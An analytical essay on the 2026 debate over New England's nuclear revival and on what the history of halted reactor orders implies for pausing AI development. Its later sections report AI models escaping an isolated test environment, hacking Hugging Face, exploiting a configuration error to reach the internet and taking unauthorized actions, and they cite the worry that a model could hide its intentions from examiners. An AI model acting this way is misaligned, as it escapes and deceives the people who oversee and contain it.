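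The Massachusetts House passed its version of the climate bill in late February 2026. The repeal of the 1982 nuclear law took up one line of more than a hundred pages, according to NEPM's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026). Hadley Luddy, a Democrat from Cape Cod, co-sponsored an amendment to remove that line, then voted for the bill after the amendment failed. The final vote was 128 to 27, as reported in pv magazine USA's *Massachusetts House advances climate bill with $1 billion cut* (2026), but it was not a clear measure of support for nuclear power, because most of the public argument was about a billion-dollar cut to the state's energy-efficiency programme.

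Diane Turco, who directs the Cape Downwinders, a group formed around the closed Pilgrim plant, called the repeal undemocratic. Other opponents adopted the slogan "Let the people decide". Under current law, though, the question cannot reach the ballot because there is no waste site. Supporters of the repeal could have answered the complaint about democracy by proposing to drop the waste condition and keep the referendum, but the House bill dropped both.

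The Senate passed its own energy bill on 1 July without the repeal. The opinion piece in Common Dreams credits lobbying by a coalition of opponents, but it also overstates the 1982 law by describing it as a flat prohibition on nuclear power. The Massachusetts Senate (2026) presented its bill as a way to cut fees and smooth out seasonal price spikes, so the coalition may have influenced the bill, but this is unproven. A conference committee of six legislators then had to reconcile the two bills. It had until 5 January 2027 and had still not agreed in early December, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*.

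In March 2026 Healey and the five other New England governors, a group of four Democrats and two Republicans, told their energy agencies to work together to keep the region's existing reactors running and to explore new ones. Nuclear plants supplied a quarter of New England's electricity and gas plants supplied more than half, and the grid operator expected consumption to rise by over 40 percent in twenty years (Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Joins Bipartisan Group of New England Governors*). Their statement did not commit anyone to building a reactor, and any new plant in Maine would need voters' approval, according to the state's announcement.

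The New England states held a summit on nuclear policy at the University of Massachusetts Lowell on 30 September. Kerrick Johnson, Vermont's commissioner of public service, said he had never seen such cooperation in 25 years of watching the region. He offered the site of Vermont Yankee, where the power lines are still standing, for a new reactor (New Hampshire Bulletin's *New England states put aside differences to talk nuclear strategy* (2026)). Vermont's senate had voted to close the plant sixteen years earlier. Officials from New Hampshire and Connecticut raised Seabrook and Millstone as possible sites.

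Vermont's speaker was there mainly because of climate change, and Connecticut's because of climate change and air quality. New Hampshire's speaker, from the only one of the six states without a binding emissions target, was worried about prices. The state's governor had already ordered a study of new reactors. At a June meeting about the study in Portsmouth, a technology entrepreneur said wind and solar were "just not going to feed the beast" of demand from AI (NHPR's *Energy officials host talks focused on bolstering nuclear power in NH* (2026)).

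The speakers acknowledged obstacles to building new reactors, including cost and the lack of anywhere to send the waste. John Parsons of MIT said that the small reactors some start-ups were promoting would not supply power to the grid soon, and NextEra, which owns Seabrook, was considering only large conventional designs for the near term. New Hampshire's director of energy innovation wanted other states to try new designs first and his own to build "the Nth of a kind", the New Hampshire Bulletin reported. If every state in the region waited for others to go first, none would order a reactor, even where the law allowed it.

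### The Clamshell Alliance at fifty

The Clamshell Alliance had called for a rally outside the summit. In an op-ed published beforehand, one of its veterans expected protesters "in droves" and asked the governors not to ignore the large crowd outside (Okun, 2026). Afterwards, *“No Nukes” greets NE Governors “Go Nukes”* (Beyond Nuclear International, 2026) described the protest as well attended, while *Clamshell Alliance returns to the barricades* (Detmold, 2026) put attendance at three dozen.

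Detmold's figure is the most credible because he sympathized with the protesters and had no reason to understate their number. The rally began at eight on a Wednesday morning, which would have kept working people away. Even so, the legal rally at Seabrook in 1978 was about 500 times as large. Detmold reports that none of the governors came to the summit either, and that they sent officials instead.

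The protesters carried signs and seabird puppets, and one drove a model of a waste cask around the block in a pickup truck. Deb Katz, who lives near the waste left at the former Yankee Rowe plant, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that new reactors would be "a slap in the face" to towns that had expected the waste to be removed when their plants closed. A doctor from Physicians for Social Responsibility cited a Harvard study that linked 115,000 cancer deaths since 2000 to living near a reactor. The study found a statistical association but did not establish that the reactors caused the deaths.

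Former members of the Clamshell Alliance had met at summer reunions in New Hampshire for about thirty years, and in the autumn of 2021 they began monthly meetings online. In March 2024 they announced that they were reviving the alliance as the nuclear industry revived (Clamshell Alliance, 2024). Clamshell Alliance's *Principles of Unity, Decision-Making and Structure* (2024) describes a steering group of 14, drawn from the 43 people on the list for monthly meetings, and a mailing list of more than 450 addresses. Six people ran the website.

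Several members of the steering group had been prominent in the original alliance. They include Paul Gunter, one of the first 18 people arrested at Seabrook, Arnie Alpert, who had answered the telephone there in 1979, and Anna Gyorgy, who wrote a widely read anti-nuclear handbook that year. Another, Doug Bogen, runs the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which had contested Seabrook's licence in the 1970s. He spoke at the Portsmouth meeting in favour of offshore wind.

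The members still work in affinity groups, seek consensus and commit themselves to nonviolence, but they have changed the decision rule that did so much damage in 1979. If they cannot agree in the time allowed, 60 percent of participants can call a vote, which is decided by an 80 percent majority. Members at Worcester had considered an 80 percent threshold but chose 90 percent.

The group mostly publishes newsletters and press releases and maintains a website. Its fall 2025 newsletter carried articles on workers in the energy transition and on disputes between Indigenous nations and nuclear developers (Clamshell Alliance (2025)). Its stated aims include nonviolent direct action, abolishing nuclear weapons and teaching its own history. Members told Waging Nonviolence that they wanted to reach younger people, who remembered Three Mile Island faintly or not at all. The 2026 accounts of the Lowell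 protest do not suggest that they had succeeded.

The alliance joined the Commonwealth Coalition for Democracy and Safe Energy to lobby legislators. Clamshell Alliance's *Safe Energy Groups Oppose New England Governors’ Pro-Nuclear Summit in Lowell* (2026) puts the coalition's membership at seven, while Common Dreams puts it at more than fifteen. The coalition mainly asked residents to write to the six legislators on the conference committee. That may be a sensible use of a few dozen people, since a handful of letters can affect a one-line repeal in a bill under negotiation, and the work doesn't require 18,000 people.

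Beyond Nuclear, where Gunter is a co-director, is an advocacy group in Takoma Park, Maryland, with a small paid staff, some of whom came from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service in 2007. It publishes news and commentary, which other sites reprint, and intervenes in licensing cases. In 2024 it joined local groups in Michigan in challenging the restart of Palisades, and a licensing board rejected their objections in 2025. Because the same few people appear in the alliance, Beyond Nuclear and the reports about both, a count of organizations will overstate the number of active opponents.

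### New federal laws and orders

By 2024 Congress was more favourable to nuclear power than at any time since the 1960s. In February the House passed the Atomic Energy Advancement Act by 365 to 36. In June the Senate sent a later version, the ADVANCE Act, to President Biden by 88 to 2. The two senators who voted no were Bernie Sanders and Edward Markey, the sponsor of the failed House moratorium of 1979.

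The ADVANCE Act lowered the fees that advanced reactor developers pay for reviews and set a deadline of about two years for licensing some reactors at existing nuclear sites. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. It also loosened the ban on foreign ownership for companies from allied countries. Opponents had used that ban against Calvert Cliffs in 2012. Another 2024 law extended the limit on the industry's liability for accidents until 2065.

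President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with four executive orders. They instructed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its radiation limits and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The decision on Turkey Point had taken nearly nine years. The orders also set goals of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050 and having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

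One of these standards requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Supporters of nuclear power consider it the best example of the regulatory ratchet, because the achievable level can always fall and the rule sets no point at which reductions can stop. Detmold sees its removal as proof that the commission has dropped all pretence of protecting the public. He also objects to a plan for reactors on five Army bases that would be exempt from the commission's oversight. Both sides agree that the change is large. A president was now ordering the removal of rules that had stayed in force in the 1970s after the people who asked for them stopped campaigning.

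### Restarts, loans and the number of reactors on order

Data centres gave the industry customers it had lacked since 2008. They used 4 to 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and the government estimated that the share could nearly triple by 2028 (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026)). Their owners wanted power at all hours and could pay well for it.

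The quickest way to supply more nuclear power was to reopen closed plants. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years so that its owner could restart it. Local opponents had tried until 1985 to keep the same reactor closed. Google made a similar agreement for Duane Arnold in 2025. The company Holtec had bought Palisades to dismantle it but decided to run it instead, and obtained a federal loan of about $1.5 billion. By the middle of 2026 it had missed several target dates for the restart.

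New large reactors were much further off. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced $17.5 billion in loans for ten AP1000s, the Westinghouse design used at Vogtle, to pay for the components that take longest to make. Westinghouse and a partner company would jointly own each pair of reactors, and each would have to put in $500 million before any federal money arrived. Westinghouse would supply the parts at a fixed price. It had lost heavily on fixed-price promises in the 1960s and again at Vogtle, but this one would cover only components.

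Vogtle's two reactors cost about $35 billion, so the loans for all ten reactors would cover only about one at that price. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected the new plants to be much cheaper because builders would order in bulk and had learned from Vogtle, whose troubles he blamed on poor planning, supply problems and the pandemic. He may be right about the learning, but the industry made the same argument for standard designs in 2008.

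The department called its decision a conditional commitment, and Westinghouse had only letters of intent from seven possible partners, which the government would not name. Walton (2026) reports in *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* that analysts at the research firm Capstone thought Dominion, DTE, Entergy, Public Service Enterprise Group and WEC Energy Group were well placed to benefit. Dominion and DTE already hold licences for reactors at North Anna and Fermi that they never began building, but those reactors are of a different design. WEC is based in Wisconsin, which repealed its ban in 2016. If WEC orders a reactor, that would be the first sign that a repeal had made a practical difference.

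A letter of intent is not a contract to buy a reactor and costs little to abandon, much like the announcements that utilities made freely in the early 1970s. By the government's own description, no large power reactors were on firm order in June 2026. A post on the blog Crooked Timber that month dismissed the loan programme as theatre and said that nothing at all was happening with large reactors in the United States. The post is hostile and gets the size of the loans slightly wrong, but nothing in the official announcement contradicts it on this point. The government's target for starting construction was 2030, so there were probably still no firm orders in December 2026.

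Smaller projects had gone further. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, began work in 2024 on a 345-megawatt plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and received a federal construction permit in March 2026. Other developers were building test and pilot reactors. Crooked Timber doubts that any will succeed because all earlier efforts with small reactors have failed, but nothing comparable was under construction in 2016.

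The case for ordering large reactors again depends on forecasts that data centres will keep needing more power. Planners' forecasts of demand proved far too high in the early 1970s and again in 2008. A utility deciding in late 2026 had a friendlier Congress, a faster regulator and almost no protesters to consider, but it still had to commit billions of dollars to a plant that could not sell electricity until the mid-2030s.

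## What the record implies for a pause in AI development

For three decades, American utilities ordered no reactors that they later finished, and for most of that time few people campaigned against new ones. Since 2023, several writers have used this history to argue about an AI pause, meaning a halt or limit on developing the most capable AI systems, whether companies choose it or governments impose it. Some think the nuclear case shows that a society can reject a powerful technology and carry on much as before. Others see it as a warning that a temporary halt can last for generations.

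### How writers on AI use the nuclear halt

Jeffrey Heninger was the main author of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power as a technology that countries gave up at great cost. He estimated that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to reactors would save $16 billion a year and prevent up to 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution. The savings estimate assumes that reactors would be much cheaper under different regulation, which supporters and opponents of nuclear power dispute. Heninger thought protesters had failed to defeat nuclear power nationally, even after Three Mile Island, and that regulators had stopped it by adding safety rules. He could not tell whether this happened because regulators had poor incentives or because opponents had planned it.

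Later in 2023 Heninger applied the case to AI. He wrote that someone who learned in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead one industry stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing, and he thought regulation could stall AI in the same undramatic way. The comparison is loose, because utilities kept opening reactors through the 1980s, and Heninger conceded in a note that it was not quite fair. He also warned that bans on frightening technologies do not happen by default, and that successful ones have required a concerted effort.

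Matthew Barnett also thought a long halt was plausible, but he was much less happy about it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would restrict advanced AI by law, with no fixed end date, and delay it by more than ten years. They might ban it openly, as many countries have banned human cloning, keep extending a short pause, or add rules until development became impractical. Barnett's example of the last was American nuclear power.

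Barnett expected governments to extend a short pause by default. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so nobody could prove it was safe, and a law requiring proof might last for decades. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and officials who foresaw the jump would hesitate. California's reactor ban has similarly remained in force because nobody has met its condition on waste disposal.

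His example of an extended pause supports his argument less well. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became a permanent phase-out. But an earlier German government had already decided on a phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government had reversed. The halt became permanent because Germany had a Green party and a mass movement pushing for it.

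Barnett also argued that no country could sustain an AI ban for more than a few decades without something like a global police state, because any defecting nation could become immensely rich. Heninger replied that governments had restricted other technologies for about fifty years with ordinary institutions, though he agreed that a thousand-year pause would be different. Barnett's two claims, that a pause would be hard to lift and that it would eventually fail, are compatible if a ban can survive in one country while others continue development. Roughly this happened with reactors, which France and China built while American utilities ordered none.

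Heninger and Barnett both attribute the American halt mainly to regulators, but the order figures don't support that. Orders peaked after the courts had tightened licensing, and stopped when demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Stricter rules raised costs, but regulators never had to hold back many utilities eager to build. A government that paused AI in 2026 would have to hold back companies that want to keep building, so the nuclear case is weaker evidence for Heninger's hope, and for Barnett's fear, than either supposed.

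Charlie Harrison looked at cases in which governments or companies held back from a technology or policy after campaigners opposed it. He estimated, in percentage points, how much the campaigners had raised the chance of that outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
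| Europe's halt in approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar sunlight experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

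Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, said he was unsure of his readings, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He also chose cases in which restraint had happened, so his figures do not show how often protest fails. He gave no figure for American reactors, though he counted their strict regulation as a partial success for the movement. An estimate for the collapse in orders would have to be close to zero for the marches, which came afterwards, and somewhat higher for the intervenors. His most useful finding may be that campaigners need organizations in place before an alarming event, so that these groups can grow quickly when it comes. American opponents of nuclear power had such organizations in 1979 but lacked them after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

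By 2026 critics of AI restrictions were using the same history. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House aide to President Trump, counted bills to freeze data-centre construction in at least 14 states and more than a hundred local moratoriums. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national freeze on new centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. Pfeiffer compared these campaigners to the Clamshell Alliance, which in his view lost at Seabrook but "won the war" because the country stopped building reactors and then forgot how to build them.

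Pfeiffer makes significant errors about the timeline. He puts the peak of reactor orders in 1974, a year late, and leaves out that orders had collapsed before the Clamshell Alliance existed. His point about forgotten skills is much better, as the delays at Vogtle showed. Lost skills are also one way a halt can sustain itself, whatever started it.

### The pauses of 2026

While these arguments went on, the largest AI companies began pausing parts of their own work. In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*,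 reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI had stopped its deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its own pause two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and could return only when their team had met security criteria. Both companies had by then signed the Pacing the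 Frontier letter. Axios noted that they preferred the word "pacing" and that neither was stopping.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing means giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check, and "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day,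 according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It then trained the models without internet access and planned to keep doing so until it had adequate safeguards (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). On 18 November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

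In the newest pause, Anthropic said on 30 November that it had put off pretraining its next flagship model. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pretraining would not begin until January at the earliest and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build better ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) put the delay at six weeks or more and reported that smaller research runs continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

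Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

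### What can hold a halt in place

The halt in reactor orders lasted because nobody expected to profit from new reactors. A change in prices could end it, and expensive natural gas nearly did in 2008. Utilities had to file their applications publicly, so anyone interested could follow the revival. By then the organized opposition was a few groups with lawyers, and they did much less to stop the revival than cheap shale gas and construction costs did. A halt like this doesn't need defenders while building is unprofitable, and there is little they can do to preserve it once the economics improve.

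No leading AI company was in that position in December 2026. A financial crash could put them there if investors stopped paying for chips and data centres. The halt would then end when funding returned or training became cheap enough. Outsiders might learn that it had ended only when someone released a new model.

A legal moratorium, by contrast, can last because repealing a law takes effort and few people care enough to make it. The state reactor bans lasted for decades this way, but they were easy to repeal once someone with influence wanted it. A repeal at least leaves a public record, which even a small coalition in Massachusetts was able to follow.

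The United States has no national law that pauses AI. Like California's law, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stay in force until the federal government did something it may never do. If Congress passed the bill, it could therefore last a long time, which makes Barnett's worry reasonable. But an AI ban would face an organized campaign for repeal from its first day, because it would immediately cost some of the country's richest companies money. California's utilities, by contrast, had little reason to lobby for a reactor they were not planning. Supporters of an AI ban would have to stay organized, much as Bill Moyer told opponents of reactors to do in 1987.

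Amodei wants Congress to enact something milder than a ban. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, the law would make each leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. This would slow the companies without stopping them, and they could tolerate it, so the law might survive more easily than a ban would. A future Congress could lengthen the wait by changing one number, which would start a regulatory ratchet.

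A company can also keep to its own decision. The closest nuclear case is Pacific Gas and Electric's 2016 promise to close Diablo Canyon, which lasted only six years even though it was backed by a signed agreement and commercial reasons. Anthropic's delay has less backing, because the company decided on it alone and can end it alone.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the pause had happened. The company never announced the original November date, and nobody else will see pretraining begin. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company described a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so the outsiders with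 the most formal power over it are now shareholders, who have more reason to object to a long pause than to its end. In the 1970s, by contrast, lenders' doubts discouraged utilities from building reactors.

Outside evaluators are supposed to make up for some of this secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the promise to admit them excellent, but added that the companies had not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with enough access could notice that a company had broken its 14-day rule, but might not be able to stop it.

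None of the AI pauses in force in December 2026 could be called self-sustaining. Anthropic's delay has an announced earliest end date, and OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra only until the model meets the company's safety standards. Both companies kept their chips, staff and customers, so they did not lose capacity as American reactor builders did. Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release was also temporary, lasting from February to June. The Next Web's timeline of the company's year listed the later release alongside a weakening of its safety pledge.

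Amodei would say that this underrates competition. He argues that safe practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, and that a company that restrains itself leads its rivals to do the same. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access for evaluators. If the same pressure worked on pauses, they could last without a protest movement or a law. So far the companies have matched each other's promises, but each has decided for itself when to end its pauses.

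### How much warning each halt gives

People who want a halt to last need to learn that it is ending while they can still act. The table compares several cases.

| Halt | What ended it, or could | Time opponents had |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor orders | Georgia Power applied to build at Vogtle in March 2008 | About 4 years before the licence and 15 before the first power |
| Massachusetts's reactor ban | The governor proposed repeal in May 2025 | 18 months and counting, before any order |
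| Agreed closure of Diablo Canyon | The governor proposed an extension in August 2022 | A few weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August 2026 | 10 days after the company announced the hold |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026 | None, since the company announced it afterwards |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic decides that it is ready | About a month's notice of the earliest date |

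Opponents of Vogtle had time to intervene in the licensing case, sue and lose, and still had more than a decade left before the plant produced any electricity. They could have rebuilt a movement in that time if enough people had wanted one. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which was too short to organize even a small protest, although people knew in advance when it would end.

Diablo Canyon is the exception among the nuclear cases, but it is probably the best guide to an AI pause. The reactors already existed, so the state only had to let them keep running, and legislators decided within weeks. An AI company that pauses training is in the same position, because its data centres are already built and its engineers are still employed. A pause on building new data centres would give more warning of a reversal, because construction takes years and needs permits.

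### Testing the comparison with reactors

The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is how soon an investment brings in revenue. A utility might wait ten or fifteen years for a reactor's first revenue, while AI companies sell a model within months of training it. Anthropic released one new model in September and two in November, during the same period it was publishing essays on pacing AI development, according to Tech Trenches. Each week of a pause would therefore cost AI companies visible revenue, a loss no utility faced when it declined to order a reactor.

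The AI industry as a whole has more in common with the utilities than a comparison with a single model suggests. It relies on outside money for chips and buildings that will take years to pay for themselves, and Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed, according to UA.News. Utilities were also confident in 1973, and two years later they had almost stopped ordering reactors. A collapse in investors' confidence is the most likely way for the same thing to happen to AI. But a bankrupt AI company's chips would still work, and a buyer could use them to train models at a discount, whereas a half-built reactor was of little use to anyone.

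Costs have also moved in opposite directions. By Heninger's figures, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, so a utility had less reason to resume each year. The cost of training an AI system to a given level keeps falling. Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, which is elevenfold. If the price of computing halves every *h* years, and better methods halve the computing needed every *a* years, the time until training costs what it did before the ban is

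log₂(11) ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*a*)

Barnett took *h* to be two to three years, based on the historical record. With hardware progress alone, the ban's effect would wear off in seven to ten years. He also cited an estimate from computer vision that *a* was about nine months. With both trends, the effect would wear off in about two years.

Heninger replies that progress would not continue at that rate under a ban, because money and talent would leave for other industries. He is surely right that it would slow, since much of the recent progress has come from a few well-funded companies. But the ban would have to be strict enough to drive them out, and the 2026 pauses allowed research to continue. The most advanced systems may also keep getting more expensive even as older levels of capability get cheaper to reach. That would make it easier to pause work on the most advanced systems than to stop others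 from catching up to the point where that work paused.

The small number of AI companies makes a pause easier to arrange. Dozens of utilities decided separately about reactors, each with its own commission and forecasts, and no meeting could have brought them all to stop. Four AI companies could agree on a slower pace in a day, although Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination raise legal problems and need government support. Heninger also notes that at several points in the supply chain only one or a few firms in the world can do the most advanced work, so a regulator would have few places to watch. But an agreement among so few companies would be fragile, because one that left would take the lead. Utilities had stopped for their own reasons, so one utility's change of mind did not give the others a reason to follow.

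Foreign competition hardly affected the reactor halt. A French reactor could not take customers from a utility in Georgia, so American companies lost nothing directly when other countries kept building. Pfeiffer counts 61 reactors running and 39 under construction in China, a gap that Americans tolerated for decades. But AI companies sell the same product worldwide, and governments regard the technology as a military asset. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI before democracies do. Anthropic had already included the same concern in a June proposal, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such a pause could work only if American and Chinese companies stopped together and could verify each other's compliance.

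Critics of Amodei disagree about how much this rules out. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as the race allowed. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Washington has other ways to slow China down. Heninger argues more generally that countries copy a technology much more easily than they invent it, so a pause by the leaders would slow their followers too. Harrison's cases of Sweden and Kazakhstan show that governments sometimes give up weapons their own officials consider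 vital, though both countries had other strong reasons to do so.

Reactors were also easy to see, and protesters could gather at the building sites, while a training run isn't visible from the road. Those who favour a pause answer that large AI systems need vast numbers of specialized chips, made by very few companies, and buildings that use as much power as a town, and that governments could track both. Data centres already attract the kind of local opposition that reactors did in the early 1970s. Pfeiffer reports that more than 3,700 people filed protests over water rights for one project in Utah, and that several council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their jobs after approving another.

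Monitoring buildings and chips would make a ban on new data centres enforceable, and neighbours would notice a breach without the government's help. Monitoring would do less to enforce a pause on training, because the same building can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and an inspector outside could not tell which. Someone would need to check the company's records, and Amodei has embedded evaluators in mind for that job. He accepts that voluntary promises will not bind every company and wants Congress to make the evaluators compulsory.
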